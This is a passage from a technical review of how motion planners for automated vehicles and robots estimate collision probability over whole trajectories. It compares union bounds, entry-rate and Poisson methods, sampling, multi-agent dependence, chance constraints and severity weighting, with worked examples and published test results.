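*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the union bound to turn safety levels for single instants into a guarantee for the whole trajectory. To guarantee a total collision probability below 1 per cent over 25 instants, a planner must keep each instant below 0.04 per cent. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) limits the collision probability at each instant separately. A trajectory that meets a 1 per cent limit at each of 25 instants could still have a total collision probability of up to 25 per cent.

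### Why finer time steps make the estimate worse

If the forecaster gives ten positions per second instead of five, nothing changes on the road, and each overlap probability is still 1 per cent. But the independent calculation gives $1-0.99^{50}$, or 39 per cent, and the union bound gives 50 per cent. With 500 instants, the independent calculation gives more than 99 per cent. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) calls both methods "asymptotically tautological". As the steps get finer, the sum grows without limit and the independent estimate approaches 1, whatever the trajectory.

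However, successive positions are nearly the same. In the earlier example, the gap between the two cars has a standard deviation of 2.8 metres. If the gap's errors at instants 0.2 seconds apart were independent, the gap would typically change by 4 metres in that time, which means a relative speed of 20 metres per second in a random direction. With a correlation of 0.99 between the two errors, the typical change is 0.4 metres, or 2 metres per second, which is much more realistic for traffic.

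Coarse time steps cause the opposite error, because a collision can begin and end between two instants. If two cars cross at right angles at 50 kilometres per hour, their relative position changes by 9.8 metres in half a second. For cars of 4.5 by 2 metres, the longest straight line through the relative positions at which they overlap is 9.2 metres, so a forecaster with half-second steps could miss even a direct hit. For this reason, *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) notes that no method based on separate instants is guaranteed to overestimate or guaranteed to underestimate the result. The union bound limits only the probability of a collision at the instants included in the sum.

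A simple identity shows what is missing. The sum of the overlap probabilities is the average number of instants in overlap, counting the futures without a collision as zero. Therefore

$$P(\text{collision})=\frac{\sum_t P(E_t)}{\text{average number of overlapping instants in a colliding future}}.$$

If an overlap lasts one second on average, a colliding future sampled at five positions per second has an average of five overlapping instants. Dividing the summed probability of 25 per cent by 5 gives a collision probability of 5 per cent. At ten positions per second, the sum is 50 per cent and the divisor is 10, so the result is the same. The planner therefore needs an estimate of how long an overlap would last if both vehicles kept going. Covariances for separate instants, like those from MAP-Former, don't provide one.

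Some methods skip the division. Steppich and Gerdts (2026), in *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems*, integrate the overlap probability over time. This gives the expected time in overlap, but they interpret it as an expected number of collisions. An obstacle certain to be in the way for two seconds gives a value of 2, and one certain to be in the way for half a second gives 0.5, although each means one certain collision. Their measure can still help an optimiser avoid dangerous trajectories, and they acknowledge that acceptable thresholds may have to come from empirical data.

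Using the highest of the overlap probabilities, rather than their sum, avoids counting the same collision twice but misses collisions that happen in other futures at other times. Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, measured the errors of both methods for a simulated robot on 100 planned paths among fixed obstacles. Compared with 100,000 simulated runs per path, the highest value was too low by 40 percentage points on average, and the sum, capped at 100 per cent, was too high by 41. The planner had checked only that the intended positions were free of obstacles, so many of the paths were dangerous. On safer paths both errors would be smaller in percentage points.

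### Three assumptions about dependence along a path

Paiola and colleagues compare three assumptions about how collisions at different points of a path are related. Under complete independence, the danger is new at every point, as when a robot drives through falling debris. Under complete dependence, the uncertainty is fixed from the start, as with a stationary pillar whose position is unknown. The robot hits the pillar if the pillar is anywhere in the area the robot sweeps, so one integral over that area gives the exact collision probability. The intermediate assumption allows collisions only in newly swept area, as for a boat among slowly bobbing mines.

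For a straight path, the intermediate assumption gives $1-e^{-p}$, where $p$ is the probability under complete dependence. The two are almost equal when $p$ is small, but when $p$ is 50 per cent the intermediate assumption gives 39. Paiola and colleagues also show that for very small objects the probability grows at the same rate with size under both assumptions. They call this rate the risk density and multiply it by the combined radius $R$ of robot and obstacle to estimate the collision probability:

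$$P\approx R\,r_d,\qquad r_d=2\int \mathcal N\big(\boldsymbol\mu(s)-\boldsymbol\mu_O;\,\mathbf 0,\Sigma_r\big)\,\lVert\boldsymbol\mu'(s)\rVert\,ds.$$

Here $\boldsymbol\mu(s)$ is the robot's intended path, $\boldsymbol\mu_O$ is the obstacle's mean position and $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance of their relative position. The robot sweeps a strip of width $2R$, and the formula multiplies this width by the density along the middle of the strip. The result doesn't depend on the number of time steps, because the integral runs over distance.

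The density along the middle of the strip can differ greatly from the average across it. Suppose the ego vehicle drives past a stationary car, and the distance between their centrelines has a mean of 4 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. If they touch whenever the centrelines come within 2 metres, the collision probability is 2.3 per cent. The risk density gives 0.05 per cent, because it uses the density where the centrelines coincide, 4 metres from the mean, while nearly all the collision probability comes from positions about 2 metres from the mean. Du Toit and Burdick's approximation for a single instant has the same weakness.

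In a test with small discs, three paths and ten levels of uncertainty, the risk density had an overall error about a tenth lower than the sum over 50 points. The largest single error was about the same for both, at 0.29 and 0.28. When Paiola and colleagues used the risk density to find short paths with a collision probability of at most 20 per cent, it underestimated the probability every time, and some of the paths exceeded the limit.

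Another drawback in traffic is that the formula assumes the same covariance along the whole path, while uncertainty about a moving car grows with time. Errors in predicting a driver also fit none of the three assumptions exactly. For example, a driver who goes faster than forecast will probably keep doing so for the next few seconds, but may still brake when the ego vehicle appears.

### Counting entries instead of overlaps

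A collision happens when the other vehicle enters the region of colliding positions, and a vehicle normally enters it only once, however long it then stays. In *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, Altendorfer and Wilkmann therefore compute the rate of entries and integrate it over time. For the front edge of the ego vehicle, which lies at $x_0$ and stretches from $y_L$ to $y_R$, the rate is

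$$\nu(t)=\int_{y_L}^{y_R}\int_{-\infty}^{0}(-\dot x)\;p_t(x_0,y,\dot x)\;d\dot x\,dy.$$

$p_t$ is the joint density of the other vehicle's relative position and its relative velocity $\dot x$, which is negative when the vehicle is approaching. A faster approach carries more probability across the edge per second, so the velocity appears as a factor. The total rate is the sum of the rates at the four edges. Its integral over time is the expected number of entries, which has no unit and is an upper bound on the probability of entering at least once.

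The entry rate depends on the cars' relative velocity, even when the overlap probability at a given instant is the same. For the two cars with a mean distance of 10 metres between their centres, the overlap probability without correlation is 3.9 per cent, and the density of the gap at the point of contact, 5 metres, is 0.030 per metre. If the gap is certain to be closing at 1 metre per second, the entry rate is 3.0 per cent per second. If the relative speed is independent of the gap, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, the rate is 1.2 per cent per second. If both cars drive at exactly the same speed, the rate is zero.

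Altendorfer and Wilkmann tested the formula with three million simulated trajectories for each of two starting positions of the other vehicle, one 10 metres straight ahead and one 10 metres ahead and 10 metres to the right. About 1.9 million trajectories collided from the first position and 2.2 million from the second, and the calculated rates closely matched the simulated ones over time. The upper limit was nearly exact because trajectories rarely enter the ego vehicle's outline twice. In a run of ten million, only 0.2 per cent of those that collided did so. Choosing the instants adaptively reduced the number of evaluations from 120 to 12 or 13.

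These tests treat the other vehicle as a single point. To account for its length and width, Altendorfer and Wilkmann calculate a separate rate for each of its four corners, but these rates matched the simulations less well. Another way to account for size, if the headings are known, would be to replace the ego vehicle's outline with the combined region for both outlines.

#### Entries between forecast instants

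A planner that has only positions at fixed instants can count entries by comparing neighbouring instants. The probability of overlap now but not one step earlier is $P(E_t)-P(E_{t-1}\text{ and }E_t)$. Adding these up gives

$$P(\text{collision})\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(E_t)-\sum_{t=2}^{T}P(E_{t-1}\text{ and }E_t).$$

Patil and Tanaka use this inequality as a simplified form of a bound by Hunter. In their test, its average error was 10 percentage points, compared with 41 for the plain sum. It took 0.18 seconds per path, while the simulation took 47 seconds.

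To see how much the correlation between neighbouring instants matters, suppose that a collision occurs when the gap, which has a Gaussian distribution, falls below a fixed threshold, and that the probability of this is 1 per cent at each of 25 instants.

| Correlation between neighbouring instants | Upper limit on the collision probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8% |
| 0.9 | 12.0% |
| 0.99 | 4.6% |
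| 0.999 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 1.0% |

Finer steps no longer inflate the result if the gap changes smoothly. Halving the step then raises the correlation from 0.99 to about 0.9975, and the bound for 50 instants is 4.7 per cent. In Patil and Tanaka's simulations, the robot received a new random push at every step, so finer steps did loosen this bound, though much more slowly than they loosened the plain sum.

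For such random pushes, exact results exist in continuous time. In Brownian motion, an error that starts at zero is always as likely to move up as down, so the probability that it has crossed a line by a given time is exactly twice the probability that it is beyond the line at that time. *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (Patil and Tanaka, 2022) builds on this rule to include collisions between the instants. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) similarly uses classical results about when a random process first leaves a safe region. Both need a model of how the error develops over time. Brownian motion suits a robot that slips and drifts, but it suits a human driver less well, because a driver in a hurry stays in a hurry and the prediction error therefore tends to persist in one direction.

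A forecaster could supply the correlation between neighbouring instants with little extra output. Once the candidate trajectory is fixed, the covariances of one other car at 25 separate instants take 75 numbers per mode. Including the covariances between neighbouring instants raises the total to 171, while including those between all pairs of instants would raise it to 1,275.

### A shortcut from motor racing

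Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, estimate the trajectory collision probability from overlap probabilities alone. They treat collisions as a Poisson process, in which events occur at random with a rate that changes over time. With $P(t)$ as the overlap probability at time $t$, they set the rate to $\lambda(t)=P(t)/(1-P(t))$ and compute

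$$P(\text{collision})=1-\exp\Big(-\int_0^{T}\lambda(t)\,dt\Big).$$

The method was tested on 446 overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One video game. The ego vehicle's recorded path served as the plan, and the other car's path was given a preset uncertainty whose standard deviation grew to 1 metre over six seconds. The reference values came from sampling 2,000 trajectories of the other car and checking each for collisions at 128 instants.

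| Method | Mean absolute error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson process | 0.065 | 1 ms |
| Poisson process with sampled overlap probabilities | 0.058 | 8 ms |
| Risk density | 0.285 | 0.5 ms |
| Independent instants | 0.450 | 0.4 ms |
| Highest overlap probability, cars as circles | 0.477 | 0.6 ms |
| Sampling 2,000 trajectories | reference | 55 ms |

The Poisson method was far more accurate than assuming independence. The poor result in the fifth row is only weak evidence against using the highest value, because circles greatly exaggerate the overlap of two racing cars side by side. More accurate overlap probabilities lowered the error only from 0.065 to 0.058, which suggests that most of the remaining error comes from how the method combines instants.

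The formula is flawed, however, because its result depends on the unit of time. A rate must have a unit such as "per second", but $P/(1-P)$ has none. With an overlap probability of 1 per cent for five seconds, the formula gives 4.9 per cent with time in seconds, 40 per cent in tenths of a second and 0.08 per cent in minutes. When probabilities are small, using seconds amounts to assuming that an overlap lasts one second on average. This may be about right for two cars racing side by side, but two cars that cross at right angles at 50 kilometres per hour would overlap for less than half a second, so the formula would underestimate their collision probability by more than half.

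An average error of 6.5 percentage points may be acceptable in a race, but it is too large for choosing between candidate trajectories with collision probabilities of 0.1 and 1 per cent.

### Sampling whole futures

All these methods need or assume something about how errors persist over time. A forecaster that generates whole trajectories has learned this from data. The planner can sample many futures from it, follow the candidate trajectory through each, and compute the fraction with at least one collision. Each colliding future counts once, however long the overlap lasts, and the calculation needs no formula for the outlines or headings.

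This is usually the simplest choice when the forecaster moves all road users forward together in short steps and the collision probabilities are not too small. With 2,000 sampled futures, a collision probability of 5 per cent has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Estimating much smaller probabilities takes far more samples, as it does at a single instant. The planner also needs new samples for each candidate trajectory if the forecasts for other drivers depend on its plan.

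Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of rare collisions. The program simulates dangerous disturbances more often than they really occur, then weights each simulated future to correct for this. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling, 2016) used this method for a simulated aeroplane with a collision probability of 0.4 per cent. Fewer than 500 samples gave a usable estimate with a confidence interval in one to two seconds. That is too slow for a car that has to compare many candidate trajectories several times per second, though the samples could run in parallel.

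Sampling whole futures from MAP-Former's covariances would require choosing a correlation over time, and the collision probability would depend on that choice.

Its joint modes do carry some information across time, because a driver who goes first in a given mode does so at every instant. To use this information, the planner must combine the instants within each mode before it averages over the modes. In the earlier example with the entering car, the overlap probability was 40 per cent if the car goes first and 0.1 per cent if it waits, or 12 per cent overall. Suppose these figures hold at each of five instants. If the planner uses the overall figure and treats the instants as independent, it calculates a 47 per cent probability of overlap at one or more instants, although the car goes first only 30 per cent of the time. If it treats them as independent within each mode and then averages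 over the modes, it gets 28 per cent.

### Adding more road users

For a fixed candidate trajectory, let $A$ be the event that the ego vehicle collides with one road user and $B$ the event that it collides with another. Then

$$P(A\text{ or }B)=P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B).$$

Here "$A$ and $B$" means that the ego vehicle would overlap with both road users if everyone kept going. If $A$ and $B$ each have a probability of 5 per cent, the probability of overlapping with at least one road user is between 5 and 10 per cent, and it is 9.75 per cent if the events are independent. The dependence between the two other road users can therefore change this probability by a factor of two at most. By contrast, in an earlier example, the correlation between the ego vehicle and another car changed the overlap probability by a factor of a thousand.

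Whether correlation between the two cars' errors raises or lowers the collision probability depends on the manoeuvre. Suppose the ego vehicle turns across two lanes with two cars approaching side by side, and hits either car if that car arrives early enough. If both arrival errors are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8, the probability of hitting at least one car is 7.5 per cent, because the two cars tend to arrive early together. Now suppose the ego vehicle merges into the gap between two cars in one lane. It hits the front car if that car is too far back and the rear car if that car is too far forward. With a correlation of 0.8, these two conditions almost never occur together, and the probability of a collision is 10 per cent. A correlation of −0.8 would lower it to 7.5 per cent.

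Most planners treat road users as independent. *CoSel* (2026) first checks each predicted mode of each road user for a collision at any time, then adds up the weights of the safe modes, which is the right order for handling time and modes. It then multiplies the resulting probabilities over all road users, which assumes independence, although it acknowledges that interacting road users are correlated. In two towns whose maps were new to its forecaster, the observed collision frequency was 0.24 when the predicted probability was 0.35. The independence assumption may explain part of this overestimate, but wrong mode weights could also cause it.

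Blake, Bordallo and colleagues (2018), in *FPR*, also start from independent obstacles but replace the product with a sum. They can then add the densities of all obstacles into one map and reuse it for every candidate path. They tested the method on scenes such as a car park with 35 cars. They note that the sum is close to the true probability when the risk is small. This holds for independent obstacles, because two events with a probability of 1 per cent each coincide only once in 10,000 cases. If the obstacles share a cause, however, the two events could almost always happen together, and the sum would be nearly twice the true probability. The sum is an upper limit however the events are related, whereas the product, which assumes independence, could be slightly too low.

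Shared modes capture part of this dependence, as they do across time. Suppose that in a mode with a weight of 0.2, the ego vehicle hits each of two pedestrians with a probability of 25 per cent, and in all other modes it hits neither. The total probability of hitting each pedestrian is then 5 per cent. Combining the pedestrians within the mode gives a probability of $0.2\times(1-0.75^2)$, or 8.75 per cent, of hitting at least one. Treating the two totals as independent would give 9.75 per cent.

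#### What a density for two other road users adds

A pair density for two road users other than the ego vehicle gives the probability that the candidate overlaps with both at the same instant. The formula for $P(A\text{ or }B)$ subtracts $P(A\text{ and }B)$, which also includes cases where the candidate hits them at different times, such as one after one second and the other after two. The pair density doesn't cover these cases because it again lacks correlation across time. The planner can still safely subtract the same-instant probability from $P(A)+P(B)$. That probability is never greater than $P(A\text{ and }B)$, so the result is an upper limit on $P(A\text{ or }B)$, though less precise than if $P(A\text{ and }B)$ were known.

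For many road users, Hunter's bound (also known as the Hunter–Worsley bound) extends this idea:

$$P(\text{any collision})\;\le\;\sum_i P(A_i)-\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal T}P(A_i\text{ and }A_j).$$

The set $\mathcal T$ is a spanning tree, a set of links that connects all the road users without forming a loop. The planner picks the tree with the largest sum of joint probabilities. A loop could make the total omit some collisions. For example, if the ego vehicle would hit three road users in one possible future, the first sum counts that future three times. A tree has at most two links among these three road users, so the second sum subtracts the future at most twice, and at least one count remains. A loop of three links would subtract it three times, leaving no count.

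With 24 other road users there are 276 pairs to compare, and the tree uses 23 of them. Patil and Tanaka tested the same bound with time steps in place of road users. Choosing the best tree instead of linking neighbouring steps lowered the average error from 10.3 to 8.6 percentage points but increased the running time from 0.18 to 2.4 seconds. Joint probabilities for distant road users are usually tiny, so a planner in traffic could restrict the search to the few road users that come near its path.

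Even exact pair probabilities leave the total uncertain. Suppose there are three road users, the ego vehicle hits each with a probability of 2 per cent, and it hits any given two of them with a probability of 1 per cent. The general formula is

$$P(A\text{ or }B\text{ or }C)=6\%-3\%+P(A\text{ and }B\text{ and }C).$$

If collisions always happen exactly two at a time, the last term is zero and the total is 3 per cent. If the third collision happens whenever any two do, the last term is 1 per cent and the total is 4 per cent, which is also Hunter's bound. The probabilities for each pair are the same in both cases.

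A joint Gaussian density for all three road users at one instant would settle the question, because its means and covariances determine it completely. However, the pairwise covariance matrices would have to be consistent with each other, which separate predictions do not guarantee. The answer would also depend on the three errors being jointly Gaussian, which cannot be confirmed from the pairs alone.

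### When two others may collide ahead

A pair that excludes the ego vehicle matters most when its two vehicles might collide in the ego vehicle's path. At the roundabout, the third car may pull out in front of the car ahead. If they collide, they could block the entry just as the ego vehicle arrives. The separate forecasts do not include this danger because the cars keep moving in both of them.

Suppose the pair density for these two cars gives a 2 per cent probability that they collide. The ego vehicle is following at 9 metres per second, reacts after 0.3 seconds and can brake at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs 8.5 metres to stop. If the cars ahead stopped instantly when they collided, a candidate with a gap of 6 metres would hit them even with full braking, which adds as much as 2 percentage points to its collision probability. A candidate with a gap of 10 metres would stop in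 time and add nothing. The cars would usually slide some distance after colliding, so the first candidate's increase would be smaller.

A good separate forecast for the car ahead already includes the chance that it will make an emergency stop for a third car pulling out, so the planner can keep enough distance without a pair density. The pair density only adds the information that the car ahead tends to stop in the same futures in which the third car is in the way. This correlation affects how the probabilities of colliding with each car combine.

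A Gaussian pair density would be only a rough guide to collisions between two other cars. It is fitted to recordings in which collisions are rare, so its overlap probability depends on the tails of the distribution. It also doesn't rule out the two cars passing through each other, and it doesn't predict where they come to rest after a collision.

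## Ranking and rejecting candidate trajectories by risk

Once a planner has a collision probability for each candidate, it can add that probability to the candidate's other penalties, such as those for delay and hard braking, and choose the candidate with the lowest total. Or it can set a limit on the probability, called a chance constraint, reject every candidate above it, and choose the remaining candidate with the lowest total of the other penalties. The two methods can select different candidates from the same estimates.

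Suppose the entering car may pull out in front of the ego vehicle while another car follows close behind and a cyclist rides along the edge of the road. The ego vehicle can keep its speed, brake, or swerve around the entering car. Swerving takes it close to the cyclist. In the table, the driving cost measures delay and discomfort, and the total cost is the driving cost plus half a point for each percentage point of collision probability. Risk is the collision probability in per cent multiplied by the severity, which is 1 for hitting the entering car at full speed.

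| Candidate | Driving cost | Collision probability | Total cost | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 3% | 1.5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Brake | 4 | 0.4% | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Swerve | 2 | 0.8% | 2.4 | 8 | 6.4 |

Keeping speed has the lowest total cost, but a limit of 1 per cent on the collision probability rules it out. The planner then swerves, because swerving has a lower total cost than braking. A limit of 1 on risk rules out swerving as well, because hitting a cyclist is so much worse, and leaves only braking.

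A higher weight on collision probability would also change the choice. Above 0.9 points per percentage point, swerving has the lowest total cost, and above 5 points braking does. But no single weight enforces a 1 per cent limit everywhere, because the planner will accept a higher probability whenever the safer candidates have a higher total cost. A limit, however, treats 0.01 and 0.99 per cent alike and may reject every candidate. For example, if the planner ignored the following driver's reaction to the ego vehicle's braking, it might put the collision probability of braking at 6 per cent. The risk would then be 1.2, and all three candidates would fail.

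### What the limit applies to

Many planners apply the risk limit to each instant separately. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) rejects a plan if the probability of hitting anyone exceeds the limit at any one time, and *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* also applies its limit at each instant. As with the 25 instants earlier, the total risk over the trajectory can be many times the limit.

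Even a limit on the collision probability of a whole trajectory is hard to interpret as a level of safety. A car that completed one five-second plan after another, each with a true collision probability of 1 per cent, would have about seven collisions per hour. But in practice the planner replaces each plan within a fraction of a second, usually before the dangerous part begins. The limit is therefore closer to a tuning parameter than to an accident rate.

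Some planners need a further check on the plan they finally choose. Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds*, use a method called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). It generates several hundred random candidates, gives each a weight that falls exponentially with its cost, and drives the weighted average. Their risk cost combines both rules:

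$$C_{\text{risk}}=\omega_{\text{soft}}\,P+\omega_{\text{hard}}\,\mathbf 1[P>\sigma].$$

The first term penalises any collision probability $P$. The second adds a large penalty when $P$ exceeds the limit $\sigma$, so candidates above the limit have almost no influence on the average. If every candidate is above the limit, the planner still returns a plan that keeps the violation small.

The average of permitted candidates may itself exceed the risk limit. If half of them pass a pedestrian on the left and half on the right, the average goes straight through the pedestrian. Trevisan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the resulting plan stays within the limit, but they accept this because the robot carries out only the first step before it plans again.

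A final check would catch such a plan. It would also let the planner rank candidates with a fast method, such as MoCCA's single moving circle, and then test the top-ranked one with a slower method that never underestimates the collision probability. This helps because the candidate with the lowest estimate is often one whose probability the fast method has underestimated.

### How severe a collision would be

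*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* defines risk as expected severity. It multiplies the severity $s$ of each possible collision by its probability density and integrates over all relative positions $\mathbf r$, headings $\theta$ and speeds $v_o$ of the other car that lead to a collision:

$$R=\int_{\text{collisions}} s(\theta,v_e,v_o)\;p(\mathbf r,\theta,v_o)\;d\mathbf r\,d\theta\,dv_o.$$

If every collision had a severity of 1, $R$ would be the overlap probability. The method covers each car with a row of circles and identifies the type of collision from the circles that touch. If the ego vehicle's front circle touches the other car's rear circle, for example, it is a rear-end collision. With $m_e$ and $m_o$ for the masses of the two cars and $v_e$ for the ego vehicle's speed, the severity is

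$$s=w\,\frac{m_e m_o}{2(m_e+m_o)}\times\begin{cases}v_e^2+v_o^2 & \text{head-on}\\ v_e^2 & \text{ego vehicle hits the other car's side}\\ v_o^2 & \text{other car hits the ego vehicle's side}\\ v_e^2-v_o^2 & \text{ego vehicle hits the other car's rear}\\ v_o^2-v_e^2 & \text{other car hits the ego vehicle's rear.}\end{cases}$$

The weight $w$ depends on the point of impact. In the tests it is 20 when one car's front hits the middle of the other, 5 when two fronts meet, and 1 otherwise. If several pairs of circles touch at once, the method averages their severities.

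In three of the tests, a car drives at 50 kilometres per hour into the side of the stationary ego vehicle. The highest risk was 121,000 for an impact at the middle, 107,000 at the front and 69,000 at the rear. The middle was rated only 1.8 times as risky as the rear, although its weight is 20 times as high. This is probably because the tests assume a standard deviation of 1.5 metres in position and 1.5 radians (86 degrees) in heading, which makes the point of impact very uncertain.

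Estimating severity adds almost nothing to the computing time. With three circles per car, estimating both severity and collision probability took 0.430 milliseconds, 0.008 milliseconds more than estimating the probability alone. Preparing for a given pair of car shapes took 6.5 seconds, but a planner can do this in advance.

The severity formula is rough. If two cars lock together in a collision, the energy that deforms them depends on the square of their relative speed. For two 1,000-kilogram cars driving at 15 and 5 metres per second, this energy is 100 kilojoules in a head-on collision and 25 kilojoules in a rear-end collision. Without the weights, the formula gives 62.5 and 50, so it greatly understates the difference between the two collisions.

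Energy is also a poor measure of harm to people outside cars. For a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 9 metres per second, the side-impact formula gives 30 kilojoules if it hits a car of the same mass, but only 3.4 kilojoules if it hits a cyclist and bicycle with a combined mass of 90 kilograms. By this measure, the cyclist's severity in the opening example would be 0.11 instead of 8, and swerving would look almost as safe as braking unless designers gave harm to cyclists a large weighting.

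The method treats the ego vehicle's motion as known and all other variables as independent, so it uses no covariance between road users. It also ignores the correlation between another car's position and its speed. Suppose that car has a mean speed of 8 metres per second with a standard deviation of 2, and reaches the ego vehicle's path in time to collide only if it drives faster than 10. Its average squared speed is 68 over all futures but 123 over those that end in a collision. Treating position and speed as independent would use the first average and underestimate the severity by 45 per cent.

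### Risk to other road users

Other road users are also uncertain about what the ego vehicle will do, and a planner that counts only its own uncertainty ignores this. A driver with the ego vehicle in their blind spot may not know that it is about to cut in. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate two risks for each pair, one from the ego vehicle's point of view and one from the other road user's. Their planner balances progress along a path against one of three measures of risk, which they call egoistic (the ego vehicle's risk only), altruistic (the others' risk only) and collective (the average of the two).

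They compared these costs in 683 simulated scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of a motorway. Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost raised the ego vehicle's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent but lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic cost did worst overall, because it put the ego vehicle at much greater risk with little further benefit to others.

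The vehicle's behaviour also changed. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic planner turned before another car arrived, while the collective planner stopped and let the car pass. Across all the T-junctions, the collective planner covered only 0.3 to 0.6 metres less on average than the egoistic planner. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its motion well, and otherwise slowed down to use a larger gap further back.

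The percentages compare the planner's own risk estimates, not collisions or injuries, and the simulated cars did not react to the ego vehicle. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, scaling a forecaster's uncertainty about the ego vehicle to three levels. They kept the severity nearly the same from both points of view, so the experiment shows little about cases where one party is much easier to injure. All variables were independent, so the planner used no cross-covariance.

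### Planners tested with collision probabilities

The planner in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* stays as close as possible to a reference path and speed while keeping the overlap probability below 20 per cent at each of ten steps, 0.2 seconds apart. In the simulated test, the vehicle has a reference speed of 6 metres per second and approaches a car travelling ahead of it at 2 metres per second. Random sampling caused failures in half of the runs. These failures never occurred when three circles represented each car, at any of three levels of uncertainty, and the vehicle kept a greater distance as uncertainty grew.

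That amounts to one run per level, since the same inputs always produce the same trajectory. The simulation had no road edges or traffic rules, and the other car's speed was constant, so the test does not show that a 20 per cent limit is safe. Only the other car's position and heading were uncertain, so there was no covariance between the two cars.

Trevisan and colleagues tested their planner on a small wheeled robot rather than a car. In simulation, the robot drove along a corridor 6 metres wide among pedestrians who started on both sides and headed for the opposite side. The planner limited the probability of collision to 5 per cent at each of 20 steps. At each step, it uses the same 20,000 random points for all 400 candidates, which lets it estimate 8,000 probabilities in about a tenth of a second. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot reached the end without a collision.

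| Planner | 4 people | 8 people | 12 people | Mean time with 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI, predicted paths only | 86% | 61% | 43% | 19.0 s |
| Lowest total cost, including risk | 91% | 82% | 74% | 22.3 s |
| Limit on the whole trajectory | 99% | 96% | 96% | 21.3 s |
| MPPI with risk cost and limit | 100% | 98% | 98% | 19.9 s |

Trevisan and colleagues explain the second row by noting that, with a pure cost, even the lowest-cost candidate can be dangerous in a dense crowd. Each figure comes from about 100 runs, so the difference between 96 and 98 per cent could easily be due to chance, although the new planner was also faster. It then drove a real robot among five people for 65 seconds without a collision. The highest estimated collision probability was 5.4 per cent, slightly above the limit.

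Although the combined probability is called "joint", it assumes that the pedestrians' positions are independent, and it uses no covariance between pedestrians or between a pedestrian and the robot. The fast version also puts probability densities into a formula meant for probabilities, so where two pedestrians' densities overlap, the result depends on the unit of length.

#### Emergency steering with a real car

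Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, tested risk-based trajectory selection on a real car. A pedestrian dummy came out from behind an obstruction at 1.67 metres per second while the car approached at 50 kilometres per hour. The system first checked whether the car's current path and the dummy's predicted path led to a collision. If so, it generated braking and steering trajectories, added up the estimated risk along each, and chose the one with the lowest total. The steering trajectories had to keep the car within its lane.

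When the obstruction left enough room to stop, the car avoided the dummy by braking, as intended, in 64.7 per cent of runs. When it was too late to stop, the car avoided the dummy by steering in 88.2 per cent of runs. When the dummy passed just in front of the car without being in danger, the system still intervened half the time. Tolksdorf and colleagues defend this caution in close encounters, but passengers and following drivers would suffer from unnecessary emergency manoeuvres.

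The experimenters compared the probabilistic estimate with a simpler distance-based risk only in simulation. When the pedestrian crossed towards the middle of the car's front, the probabilistic estimate led to more correct decisions at every level of uncertainty. When the pedestrian crossed towards the front corner, the two did about equally well at first, but removing the initial collision check greatly improved the probabilistic version. The check uses a single predicted path, so the system can dismiss a danger before considering any uncertainty. A planner that uses such a check to save time could lose the benefit of a pair density in the same way. Only the pedestrian's motion was uncertain in these tests, so the system used no covariance between the pedestrian and the car.

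#### Risk maps

Planners can also use risk scores that are not probabilities. *MC-Risk* (Link, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds up separate risk maps for vehicles, pedestrians and the road, and proposes the total as a planning cost. On simulated scenes that ended in a collision, its F1 score for identifying the dangerous road users was 68.6 per cent, compared with 65.7 per cent for a simple distance threshold. The F1 score accounts for both missed dangers and false alarms. Link and colleagues have not reported results with a planner, and their map includes no covariance between road users. Because the map's values are not probabilities, a designer could not use them to set a chance constraint.

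#### The missing comparison

No published test seems to compare a planner using pair covariances with the same planner using only marginal forecasts, though a limited search could have missed one. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* gives the general formula for people whose positions depend on each other, then assumes independence to speed up the calculation. *Finding the Easy Way Through* notes the dependence but does not estimate it. *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (2024) compares joint with marginal forecasts, but it counts collisions among the predicted trajectories, not those of a vehicle that plans with them. The closest planner test is in *Driving is a Game*, where joint forecasts led to worse driving than marginal ones, but the joint forecasts linked road users through shared modes rather than covariances.

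### Planning for the worst case

Worst-case methods don't use probabilities. A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given time, within limits on its acceleration and steering. If the ego vehicle's path never touches anyone's reachable set, no collision can happen as long as those limits hold. The method needs no cross-covariance because it allows for every combination of movements. In the earlier example of two cars approaching a roundabout, it would always include the case where the leader brakes and the follower does not, however unlikely that is.

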